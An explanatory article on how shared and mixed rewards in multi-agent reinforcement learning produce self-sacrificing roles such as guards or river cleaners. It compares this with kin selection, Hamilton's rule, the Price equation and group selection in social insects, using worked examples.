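# How group rewards lead learning agents to take on self-sacrificing roles

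## Rewards, roles and sacrifice among learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers apply it to warehouse robots, driverless cars, game-playing teams and, more recently, groups of language models working together on a task. They often reward the whole group for its joint result. The agents may then settle into different roles, some of which leave the agent that fills them worse off. For example, one robot may stand watch while the others collect, or one player may clean a river while the others eat. Biologists see a similar pattern in ants and bees, whose workers raise the queen's young and mostly have none of their own. A question for both fields is which ways of rewarding a group produce such roles, and why.

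### Learning from reward

An agent in reinforcement learning observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into a probability for every possible action. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, so changing the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) changes how the agent behaves. The agent starts out acting more or less at random. Over many episodes (full runs of the task), the learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable and the others less probable.

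A reward counts as high or low relative to a baseline, which is the average result. The algorithm subtracts the baseline from the result the agent got, and the difference is called the advantage. Suppose four attempts at a task earn 3, 0, 0 and 3. The average is 1.5, so the algorithm makes the actions in the two attempts that earned 3 more likely and the actions in the other two less likely. In symbols, the weights move in the direction ∇ log π(a | o) × A, where π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and A is the advantage.

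Algorithms set their baselines in different ways. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used agents whose networks also predict future reward, and took that prediction as the baseline. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, had teams of language-model agents attempt each task 16 times and compared the attempts with one another. The researchers dropped any batch in which all 16 attempts scored the same, because it gave the algorithm nothing to compare.

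### Payoff and reward

Payoff is what an agent itself gains or loses in the task, such as apples eaten or battery charge used. Reward is the number that the learning algorithm uses. For a single agent the two usually coincide. In a group they can differ, because a designer can include other agents' payoffs, or anything else, in the reward. The algorithm in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction. It adds each player's payoff from the environment to a second term that depends on how all the players are faring, and the policy learns from the sum.

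A small experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows that the way an agent is rewarded can affect whether it gives up its own payoff for another. Two agents were in separate rooms, with all the apples in the left one. The left agent had a button that sent every apple it had not yet eaten to the other room. Agents whose reward was their own payoff did not press it. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it was ahead of the other agent, as a crude model of guilt. These agents pressed the button significantly more often, although pressing could only lower their own payoff.

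### A team that needs a guard

The possible rewards are easier to compare in a made-up example, where each of four agents on a team decides every round whether to guard. An agent that guards loses 3 points of reward. Each agent gains 2 points if at least one other agent guards, so an agent's own guarding doesn't protect it.

| Agents on guard | Payoff of each guard | Payoff of each other agent | Team total |
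|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | – | −4 |

The team does best with exactly one guard. But guarding lowers an agent's own reward by 3 whatever the others do, because it has no effect on whether someone else is guarding.

Under an *individual reward*, each agent's reward is its own payoff. Agents trained this way never guard, and the team total stays at 0.

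A *group reward* is one number, computed from the whole group's result, that every member receives. If that number is the team total, a lone guard raises every agent's reward, including its own, from 0 to 3, and a second guard would lower it to 2. The group reward is therefore highest with exactly one guard, no matter which agent it is. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, use this type of reward for teams of one chief executive agent and up to eight specialists. They add up the reward that the team earns anywhere in a task and apply the same advantage to every agent, without estimating what each one contributed.

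A *mixed reward* combines the two in a set proportion. If w is the share that depends on the group, then

reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × team total.

Since the team total includes the agent's own payoff, this equals that payoff plus w times the payoffs of all the others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls such a weight an altruism level. An agent at level 0 ignores the others' welfare, and an agent at level 1 values it as much as its own. A lone guard loses 3 and brings its three teammates a total of 6, so its reward is −3 + 6w. Guarding therefore raises its reward only when w is above one half.

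Designers choose between these structures in practice. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026), for example, compares one reward that all agents share with a hybrid that adds each agent's own consumption to the shared part.

### Shared weights

Agents can share weights as well as a reward, meaning that the same neural network computes each agent's policy. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that puts all agents' experiences in one store and trains the network on random samples from it. Each update therefore mixes signals from the whole population, and every agent then uses the updated network.

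This speeds up learning, because ten identical agents supply ten times the experience. However, *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) points out that identical agents also behave identically, which is a drawback when the task calls for them to do different things. A common remedy is to add an identifying number to what each agent observes. One network can then learn to guard when the number is 1 and to work when it is 2, 3 or 4.

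In a team of language models, text can distinguish the agents instead of a number. The chief executive in *Avalon-M1* hires specialists and writes a role description for each. They all run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and accumulated context. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to "a gene pool" because training reinforces the specialist roles that succeed.

Agents with separate networks can share a reward, and copies of one network can each receive their own payoff. An experiment that changes both the reward sharing and the network sharing at once cannot show which of them produced a role.

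### Sacrifice and role

Sacrifice is behaviour that lowers an agent's own payoff, or its chance of a later one, and raises that of others. The definition leaves out motives, so researchers can measure a learning agent's sacrifice without first deciding what the agent intends. Biologists define altruism in the same way, by an act's consequences for reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains.

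A self-sacrificing agent loses payoff but need not lose reward. Under a full group reward, the lone guard gives up 3 in payoff while its reward rises from 0 to 3. Some researchers conclude that such cases have little to do with altruism. Hughes and colleagues declined to use joint reward even as a comparison, because it "assumes away" the problem of how altruism emerges in individuals. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), which argues for training simulated societies on mixed motives, objects that a shared objective "removes the exact tension that makes cooperation a problem".

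This is correct about reward, since a guard in a fully shared scheme has no separate reward to give up. But the guard can still lose payoff, which may stand for battery charge, physical damage, a computing budget or the chance to go on running, and it matters which agent bears that loss. Sacrificing reward is different and should be harder to sustain, because the algorithm weakens behaviour that lowers reward whenever it correctly attributes the loss to that behaviour.

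A role is a lasting pattern of behaviour that differs between members of a group and fits with the others' patterns, so guarding once is not a role. If four agents take turns on guard, they make equal sacrifices and each gains an average of 0.75 a round. If one agent always guards, it loses 3 a round while each of the others gains 2. The team total is 3 a round in both cases, so a group reward does not favour either arrangement. Something else must make the role permanent, such as the agents' different starting positions, the cost of switching jobs, or chance events early in training.

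### Social dilemmas and the Cleanup game

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if they all do so. Hughes and colleagues define this more strictly by sorting policies into cooperating and defecting ones and comparing their average payoffs. Agents must get a higher payoff when all cooperate than when all defect, and a higher payoff than a cooperator gets when the rest exploit it. Defecting must also yield a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

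If cooperating means guarding every round, the guard example meets the loose definition but not the strict one, because four permanent guards would each end at −1, below the 0 they would each get with no guard. The team needs one guard at a time, so the example is about roles as well as selfishness.

Hughes and colleagues, then at the laboratory DeepMind, also introduced Cleanup, the game in which researchers have most often studied self-sacrificing roles of this sort. Five agents move around a grid that holds a field of apples and a distant river, and each sees only the squares around it. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and at 40% they stop growing. Every episode begins at that level, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the river. An agent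 gets no reward for cleaning and cannot pick apples while it is at the river. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from that of the agent fined.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives something up to provide what everyone shares. The cleaner is a little better off than the guard, since it can walk back to the field and eat some of the apples that its work made possible, but it loses the apples it could have picked while another agent cleaned. Selfish learners do badly at the game, and those of Wang and colleagues ended with a total reward near zero. With the penalty for being ahead, Hughes and colleagues got groups of five in which two agents made the sacrifice of cleaning steadily. The game is still in common use, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the version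 in Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of test games for groups of agents.

### The puzzle of the sterile worker

Natural selection preserves traits whose bearers leave more offspring, yet some insect workers are sterile. In The Brains Blog's *1. Altruism in nature*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, some of whose workers seal the nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold. He argues that even workers that seem unable to reproduce have something to give up. In most ant species, workers can still lay eggs that develop into males. Where they are fully sterile, Birch locates the sacrifice in the whole course of development into a worker, which means a sacrifice can belong to a role rather than to any single act within it.

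Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859, reproduced on Darwin Online) that sterile insects had at first seemed "actually fatal to my whole theory". Their sterility troubled him less than the workers' bodies and instincts. Worker ants, unlike their parents, lack wings and sometimes eyes, and they have no young to inherit these features. Darwin's solution was that selection can act on the family as well as on the individual. He gave the example of a gardener who cooks a good vegetable, destroying that plant, but sows seed from the same stock and expects to get the same variety again.

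Groups of learning agents sometimes keep roles like the guard's. This poses the same puzzle, because guarding lowers the guard's payoff every time, so one would expect training to remove it. There are four proposed explanations.

The kinship view holds that sacrifice spreads when it sufficiently benefits others who carry the same genes or, in the case of learning agents, perhaps the same weights. This view goes back to the biologist William Hamilton, and *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015) defends it. The group-selection view holds that self-sacrificing roles persist because groups that have them outcompete groups that do not, even though the agents in those roles do worse than their teammates. On the division-of-labour view, a group gets more done when its members specialise, as insect castes do, and some of the specialised jobs happen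 to disadvantage whoever does them. The credit-assignment view, which comes from machine learning, holds that an agent keeps a self-sacrificing job if the training algorithm credits that job with enough of the joint result.

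## The kinship view

Worker ants that raise their mother's young can pass on copies of their own genes without laying an egg, because the young carry many of the same genes. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, turned this idea into a calculation. He added up an animal's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, and gave each relative a weight: 1 for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. An act that costs an animal one offspring and gives its full siblings three more therefore pays, since half of three is more than one. In general, selection favours helping when

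rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number that others gain, and r is the relatedness between them. This is Hamilton's rule.

### Where the rule comes from

A short derivation, which Okasha and Martens (2016) give in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, starts from the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the frequency of a gene. Suppose that individuals interact in pairs and that some of them carry a gene for helping. Let x be 1 for a carrier and 0 for a non-carrier, let y be the same for its partner, and let F be its number of offspring. If offspring inherit the gene exactly, its frequency p changes in one generation by

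Δp = Cov(F, x) / F̄,

where F̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(F, x), is positive when carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. The next step is to fit a linear formula to the offspring numbers:

F = baseline − c·x + b·y + error.

Here c is how many fewer offspring a carrier has than a non-carrier with the same kind of partner, and b is how many more an individual has if its partner is a carrier. Putting this into the Price equation gives

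Δp = (rb − c) × Var(x) / F̄, with r = Cov(x, y) / Var(x).

The variance, Var(x), is positive as long as the population contains both types. The gene therefore spreads exactly when rb > c.

In this derivation, relatedness is a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that predicts the partner's gene from one's own. With two types, it is the probability that a carrier's partner is also a carrier, r + p(1 − r), minus the probability that a non-carrier's partner is a carrier, p(1 − r). If one individual in ten has the gene and the partners are full siblings, these probabilities are 55% and 5%, and the difference is one-half. For randomly matched partners, the difference is zero, however common the gene is.

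Hamilton also wanted a quantity that each organism would appear to maximise, and he called it inclusive fitness. It is the number of offspring an individual has, minus those it owes to its neighbours' help, plus its effects on the number of offspring its neighbours have, weighted by relatedness. The subtraction prevents double counting. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show the error that results from leaving it out. If a gene makes an animal give up c offspring so that its full siblings have b more, a carrier receives help worth b/2 on average, because its siblings often have the gene too. The help it gives is also worth b/2 after weighting by relatedness. Counting both puts the gene's advantage at b − c, but the correct value is b/2 − c.

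Learning agents don't need this correction, because the algorithm compares the results of an agent's own actions. If a teammate is guarding, the agent gets the 2 points of protection whether or not it also guards, so those points don't affect the comparison.

### From relatedness to shared reward

In a mixed reward, the weight w on the others' payoffs takes the place of relatedness. For the first guard in the team of four, c is 3 and b is 6, so Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold as before, w = 0.5, which is also the relatedness of full siblings.

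A designer may instead mix in the team's mean payoff. If a is the share of the reward that depends on the mean, then

reward = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × team mean.

A lone guard's own payoff is −3 and the team mean is 3/4, so its reward is −3(1 − a) + 0.75a. With nobody on guard, the reward is 0. Guarding therefore earns more reward when 3.75a > 3, or a > 0.8.

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 describe the same degree of sharing. The mean of four payoffs contains a quarter of each, so the agent's own payoff has a total weight of 1 − 3a/4 and each teammate's has a weight of a/4. Dividing the second weight by the first gives

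w = a / (4 − 3a),

which is 0.5 when a = 0.8. The conversion depends on the size of the team. Basing half of the reward on the mean (a = 0.5) makes w equal to 0.2 in a team of four, slightly less than the relatedness of half-siblings. In a team of ten it makes w only 0.09. Sharing thresholds measured in different games are therefore hard to compare until someone converts them to the same scale.

### Learners with genes

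*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) builds relatedness directly into the reward. Each agent has a genotype, a string of numbers standing for genes. The similarity h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genotypes match, so 1,1,1,1 and 1,1,1,0 have a similarity of 3/4. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the payoff of each agent it plays. The genes have no other effect, and the agents do not reproduce.

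The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by c and raises the other player's by b. The agents were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Their estimates included only the immediate reward.

One experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible genotype with six genes and two variants of each. Every agent played all the others at each step. Agents could tell which opponent they were facing but not its genotype, so they had to learn how to treat each one separately. With c fixed at 1 and b varied, the agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If b is 2, for example, the rule predicts cooperation with opponents that share at least four of the six genes. The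 result was the same whether the agents started out as cooperators, defectors or a mixture. When each agent's reward was only its own payoff, they all defected.

The other experiment tested limited dispersal, the idea that when animals stay near their birthplace, they mostly meet relatives, so even indiscriminate help tends to reach kin. Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 agents in eight communities of eight, with one genotype per community. Each agent had nine connections on average and had to treat all its neighbours alike. Cooperation was more common when fewer of the connections ran between communities and when b was larger relative to c. It was also more common than among agents rewarded only for their own payoff, though some of those agents cooperated too.

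The design explains this pattern. If connections between communities are as likely as those within them, an agent's average similarity to its neighbours is 0.49, and cooperating is worthwhile when b is more than about twice c. If between-community connections are a tenth as likely, the average is 0.75, and b only needs to be about a third larger than c.

The two experiments provide little evidence about Hamilton's theory, because the researchers put the rule into the reward. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by hb − c whatever the opponent does, so an algorithm that maximises reward has to cooperate when hb > c. Rosseau and colleagues derive this inequality before describing the experiments. Their results do show that simple learners can find the right action for dozens of opponents at once, while those opponents are learning too. In nature, and in experiments that breed robots, the weight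 r comes from inheritance, not from someone adding, for example, a queen's offspring to a worker ant's reward.

Similarity also differs from relatedness. Two genotypes picked at random from the 64 match at about half their positions, so strangers have an h of about 0.5, but their relatedness in Hamilton's sense is about zero. These agents will therefore help a stranger whenever b is more than about twice c, which natural selection would not favour. Because similarity is mutual, if one agent in a pair cooperates, so does the other, and each gains b − c. Neither ends up worse off, so the experiments produced cooperation but not a self-sacrificing role.

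### When benefits do not add up

Hamilton's rule has a single b and a single c, but in the guard example b depends on what the others are doing. The first guard brings its teammates 6 points. A second guard also gives up 3 points but only raises the first guard's payoff from −3 to −1, so b is 2. A second guard is therefore worthwhile only if w is above 1.5, and even full sharing only makes w equal to 1. A third guard brings no benefit. If each teammate guards at random with probability q, the expected benefit of guarding is 6(1 − q)². With q = 0.2 that is 3.84, and the threshold for w rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

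In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson published an attack on inclusive fitness theory, based partly on this kind of problem. Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents, and that 137 people signed one of the critical responses. In *Nowak et al. reply*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) argue that the theory works only if an individual's fitness is a sum of separate effects, one for each action. If b and c are properties of individual actions, they write, Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". They treat relatedness as one aspect of population structure among others, though they do not claim it is unimportant.

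Defenders answer that the rule is always correct if b and c are regression coefficients, as in the derivation above. The 137 signatories, led by the biologist Patrick Abbot, said that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection. *The genetical theory of kin selection*, by Gardner, West and Wild, defended Hamilton's rule in the same year against claims that it needs restrictive assumptions.

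This is mathematically true, but it changes what b and c mean. Okasha and Martens analyse a model that shows this. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, but when both partners help, each gets 0.6 less than the sum of these effects. For pairs of full siblings, Okasha and Martens's formulas give the following values.

| Frequency of helpers | c | b | rb | Result |
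|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.20 | 2.80 | 1.40 | Helping spreads |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | No change |
| Near 1 | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.30 | Helping declines |

The rule always predicts the right direction. However, c is never 1, even though a helper always loses 1 by helping. Both c and b also change as helpers become more common. If an experimenter turned a random selfish individual into a helper while helpers were rare, that individual would lose 1, not 1.2, because its partner would almost certainly be selfish. Okasha and Martens conclude that c, defined this way, has no natural causal interpretation.

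The economist Matthijs van Veelen proposes a remedy. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a whole family of rules, one for each way in which fitness can depend on the behaviour of both partners. For the sibling example, the appropriate rule has an extra term for the case in which both partners help:

0.5 × 3 − 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5p) > 1.

The cost is now 1, the benefit 3 and the interaction −0.6 at every frequency, and only p changes. Every rule in the family gives the correct direction of selection, even one that ignores the partner and puts every effect into c, so correctness is no reason to prefer Hamilton's version. His test is whether the costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes.

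But the extra terms do not make the rule predictive. Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that a regression of either kind needs the outcome of selection as an input. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares the general version of Hamilton's rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by getting more than 269 electoral votes. That statement is correct and useful for sorting explanations, but it does not predict who will win. For predictions, Birch recommends a marginal version of the rule, in which b and c are the effects of a small change in behaviour. He also argues that effects are approximately additive when selection works through small changes, which Hamilton thought was how complex adaptations arise. Others defend inclusive fitness on similar practical grounds, and Levin and Grafen (2019) call it "an indispensable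 approximation" in their title.

The marginal version suits learning agents well, because most algorithms change an agent's behaviour in small steps. At each step, guarding becomes more likely if 6w(1 − q)² > 3, where q is the teammates' current probability of guarding. Hamilton's reasoning can therefore still apply to learners despite the additivity objection, but predicting sacrifice requires knowing both the sharing weight and what the sacrifice achieves given what the others are doing.

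### Sterile workers as a test case

The best-known application of the kinship view is to sterile workers among ants, bees and wasps. Males of these insects develop from unfertilised eggs and have no father. If the queen has mated only once, her daughters all inherit the same genes from their father, so a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to her sisters but only 1/4 to her brothers. The average over equal numbers of sisters and brothers is 1/2, the same as her relatedness to her own young. Workers' closer relatedness to their sisters once seemed to explain why they raise them, but raising equal numbers of brothers cancels that advantage.

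With a queen that mates once, then, even a slight gain in efficiency should let worker sterility spread. If the queen mates twice, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings falls to 3/8, and she would have to raise more than four siblings for every three young she gave up. Biologists who reason this way expect sterile workers to evolve only where queens mate once. A family tree of the ants, bees and wasps seems to support this, since all eight origins of worker societies in it trace back to ancestors that mated once. However, Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) object in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* that most of the ancestral species seem to have mated once, whether or not they gave rise to such societies.

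Olejarz and colleagues also modelled the genetics directly. In their model, workers can lay only male eggs, which compete with the queen's male eggs, and a recessive gene makes workers sterile. If the queen mates once, the gene can spread from rarity when

E½ / E₀ > (6 + 2m) / (5 + 3m),

where E½ is the colony's output of young queens and males when half of the workers are sterile, E₀ is its output when none are, and m is the share of males that the queen produces when no worker is sterile. If workers produce all the males, output has to rise by more than 20%. If the queen already produces 80% of them, a rise of 2.7% is enough.

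When a queen mates twice, the gene for sterility reaches fewer of her workers, so its spread depends on the colony's output when a quarter of them are sterile. In one example from Olejarz and colleagues, that output has to rise by only 1.2% for the gene to spread. Suppose the colony in this example produces 2% more with a quarter of its workers sterile and 2.5% more with half. Sterility would then spread if queens mated twice but not if they mated once, the opposite of what the simple relatedness argument predicts. Olejarz and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is how a colony's output changes with its share of sterile workers.

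Later models limited this result but did not restore the simple argument. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, reports that Davies and Gardner extended the model to genes that make workers only partly sterile. They found no conditions under which sterility evolved only with multiple mating, but many under which the number of mates had no apparent effect. Nonacs also traces a disagreement between two nearly identical models of helping to what they assume happens when the mother dies. Multiple mating usually favours helping if a helper takes over the nest, while single mating does if the whole group dies with her.

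Some field evidence also fits poorly with the kinship view. In several bee and wasp species, daughters that stayed to help gained less reproductively, even counting their relatives' young, than they could have expected from leaving to breed. This may be because mothers impose the role. In the bee *Megalopta genalis*, mothers seem to do so by the way they feed their larvae. If the mother decides whether her daughters help, the number of males she has mated with makes no difference in Nonacs's models.

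These findings are evidence against predicting sterility from relatedness alone, but Hamilton's rule has always included benefit (b) and cost (c) as well. The two sides are closer on this than their tone suggests. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) write that the critics now claim only that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species evolve worker societies. Queller and his colleagues reply that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule.

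Even when relatedness is high, a worker's role is worse than the queen's. Wild and West consider a queen that can produce f offspring with the help of one worker. If the two swapped roles, the worker would gain f offspring of her own and lose only the indirect benefit of helping, rf, where r is relatedness. Unless they are clones, the worker would gain from the swap and the queen would lose. In a colony with a million workers, they put a worker's inclusive fitness at less than a millionth of the queen's. Relatedness can thus explain why a worker helps when she cannot become queen, but not which daughter becomes queen.

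## The group-selection view

A guard does worse than each of its teammates, but a team with a guard does better than a team without one. Whether guarding spreads may therefore depend on whether agents are compared with their teammates or teams are compared with each other. Darwin reasoned this way about people in *The Descent of Man* (1871), writing that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but give the tribe a large advantage over other tribes. The biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson start from this passage in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2008) and sum up their theory in two sentences: "Selfishness beats altruism within single groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Biologists call the theory multilevel selection because it treats evolution as the sum of selection between groups and selection within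 them.

### Splitting selection into two parts

In the Price equation, the starting point for deriving Hamilton's rule, the change in a gene's frequency is proportional to Cov(F, x), the covariance between having the gene (x) and number of offspring (F). George Price, who discovered the equation, showed in 1972 how to split this covariance when a population consists of groups. *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha, 2004) gives the version for groups of equal size.

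An individual's difference from the population average is its difference from its group's average plus the group's difference from the population average. If X is the group's average of x and x̄ is the population's, then

x − x̄ = (x − X) + (X − x̄),

and the same holds for F. The next step is to multiply the expression for x by the one for F and average over everyone. The cross terms vanish, because differences from a group's average add up to zero within that group. This leaves

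Cov(F, x) = covariance of the group averages + average covariance within groups.

The first part is positive if groups with more carriers have more offspring per member. The second is negative if carriers have fewer offspring than non-carriers in the same group.

In a version of the guard example with two teams of four, payoff replaces offspring. Team A has one guard, so its payoffs are −3, 2, 2 and 2. Team B has no guard, so its payoffs are all 0. The trait x is now 1 for a guard and 0 for the others, so its average is 1/4 in team A, 0 in team B and 1/8 overall. The average payoff is 3/4 in team A, 0 in team B and 3/8 overall.

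| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Between teams | ½ × (1/4 × 3/4) − 1/8 × 3/8 | +0.047 |
| Within team A | ¼ × (−3) − 1/4 × 3/4 | −0.938 |
| Within team B | All values are 0 | 0 |
| Within teams, average | ½ × (−0.938 + 0) | −0.469 |
| Total | 0.047 − 0.469 | −0.422 |

Selection between the teams favours guarding, but selection within them works against it and is ten times as strong. Suppose each agent's number of offspring is ten plus its payoff. Team A then has 43 offspring and team B has 40, so team A's share of the population rises from 50% to 51.8%. But the guard produces only 7 of team A's 43 offspring, so guards fall from 12.5% of the population to 8.4%.

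If every agent instead receives its team's average payoff, teammates all receive the same amount and the within-team part is zero. Only the +0.047 remains, and the share of guards rises to 13.0%. This is the group-selection argument for why a group reward produces sacrifice. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which draws on animal breeding and team sports, calls this effect a "shared fate" that ties each member's success to the group's.

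### When selection between groups wins

Most biologists rejected group selection in the 1960s. George C. Williams, the most influential critic, accepted its logic but argued that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter. Wilson and Wilson reply that its strength must be measured case by case, and they cite several cases in which it outweighed selection within groups.

One example is a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that produces a polymer, which forms a floating mat on unstirred liquid. Cells that do not produce the polymer grow faster within the mat, but as they spread, the mat deteriorates and sinks. Another is an experiment with viruses that infect bacteria, in which a robot moved samples between the 96 wells of a plate. When it moved them in a restricted pattern, viruses that took longer to use up their hosts outcompeted faster ones, which tended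 to die out before reaching new hosts. The level of selection can matter even without a sacrifice. In one plant-breeding experiment, selecting individual plants for leaf area had little effect, while selecting whole groups had a strong one.

Lions offer the closest parallel to the guard. Females share a territory, but only some of them bear the full burden of defending it, and the rest benefit anyway. Researchers looked for an advantage that the defenders gain within the group and found none. Wilson and Wilson conclude that selection between groups is the most likely explanation. This argument by elimination is weaker evidence than the virus experiment, in which the experimenters controlled movement between groups.

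A model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006) gives a condition for selection between groups to win. Individuals reproduce one at a time, with a probability proportional to their payoff. When a group exceeds its maximum size N, it either splits in two, with probability q, and displaces another group, or loses a random member. Each new offspring moves to another group with probability λ. Helping costs c and brings the rest of the group a total benefit b. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, restate the result: for n groups, a single helper's gene is more likely to take over the population than a gene with no effect if

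b/c > 1 + N/n + λ/q.

The formula assumes weak selection, rare splitting and migration, and large values of N and n. With 100 groups of 10 and no migration, the benefit only has to exceed the cost by 10%. With 10 groups of 10, it has to be twice the cost. If migration is as frequent as splitting, the required benefit-to-cost ratio rises by 1, because migration makes the groups more alike.

The first guard has a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, but the model does not explain its role. In the model, groups split and members migrate so rarely that one type takes over each group before the groups compete. A team with four permanent guards does worse than a team with none, so permanent guarding would lose in competition between teams as well as within them.

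A gene for guarding some of the time would do better. If all four agents guard at random with probability q (no longer the splitting probability), each has an expected payoff of

2 × [1 − (1 − q)³] − 3q,

which reaches its maximum of 0.41 when q is 0.29. A team with exactly one guard averages 0.75. Competition between teams therefore favours any mechanism that settles who guards, such as a signal or a difference in age.

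*Beneficial laggards* models groups whose joint projects need enough contributors to succeed. It also finds that selection between groups need not favour the largest number of cooperators. Cooperators and free riders can coexist stably, and the free riders help the group by keeping its total investment near the optimum. When there are two projects and cooperation has a medium cost, members can evolve to divide the projects among themselves.

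### Choosing what to compare

A learning algorithm also compares results by subtracting a baseline. The table below illustrates four possible comparisons for teams A and B, calculated from the made-up payoffs.

| Reward | Baseline | Guard's advantage | Each teammate's advantage | Each team B agent's advantage | Guarding becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own team's average | −3.75 | +1.25 | 0 | Less likely |
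| Own payoff | Average of both teams | −3.375 | +1.625 | −0.375 | Less likely |
| Team's average payoff | Own team's average | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Team's average payoff | Average of both teams | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.375 | More likely |

The first comparison discourages guarding more than a plain individual reward does, because guarding also raises the team average that the algorithm subtracts. In a team of four, subtracting the average leaves three-quarters of an agent's own payoff minus a quarter of each teammate's, so an agent gains reward by making its teammates worse off. In the kinship view's terms, the weight w on the others' payoffs is −1/3, or −1/(n − 1) in a team of n.

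Of the four combinations of reward and comparison, only a team reward compared across teams strengthens guarding. Zarov and colleagues train their language-model teams this way. If teammates share a reward but the algorithm compares them only with each other, they all have the same result and learn nothing. Comparing agents across teams does not help if each is still rewarded for its own payoff.

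Hughes and colleagues subtract a prediction that the network makes before the agent acts. The action cannot change this prediction, so subtracting it does not alter the average direction of learning. The baseline in the first row has a different effect because it includes the benefits that the guard has just brought its teammates.

A mixed reward falls between these cases. If a share a of each agent's reward depends on the team average, the within-team part shrinks to (1 − a) × (−0.469) and the between-team part stays at +0.047. Guarding has a net advantage in these two teams when a is above 0.9. The threshold is higher than the 0.8 in the kinship view because the non-guards here include three agents protected by the guard, whereas the earlier calculation compared a team with a guard to the same team without one.

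### Does the mathematics apply to learning?

Nobody is born or dies when an agent learns, so it is not obvious that equations about offspring apply. For one simple kind of learner, they do. Suppose an agent chooses among several actions at random and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. It then moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction s × u of the way towards 1, where s is a small step size, and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. Averaged over the actions it might have chosen, the change in the probability of action k is

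Δp = s × p × (reward of k − average reward),

where p is the current probability of k. This has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type's share of a population grows when its fitness is above average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator dynamics when the steps become small and frequent. The "population" in this case is the agent's own set of possible actions.

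Neural networks learn by a different rule, in which the weights move in the direction ∇ log π × A. The simplest version has a single weight θ and guards with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For this policy, ∇ log π is 1 − p if the agent guards and −p if it does not. In both cases that is x − p, so the average update is

average of A × (x − p) = Cov(A, x).

This is the covariance from the Price equation, with advantage in place of offspring. It splits into between-team and within-team parts in the same way.

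Learning removes one difficulty that biologists have with the Price equation. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that its terms have a causal meaning only under added assumptions about what causes what. A gene can be correlated with high fitness merely because its carriers tend to live in good places. A learning agent, by contrast, picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it observes, so over many runs the covariance reflects the effect of the action itself. If the agents in the guard example choose independently and rarely guard, the sharing threshold returns to 0.8.

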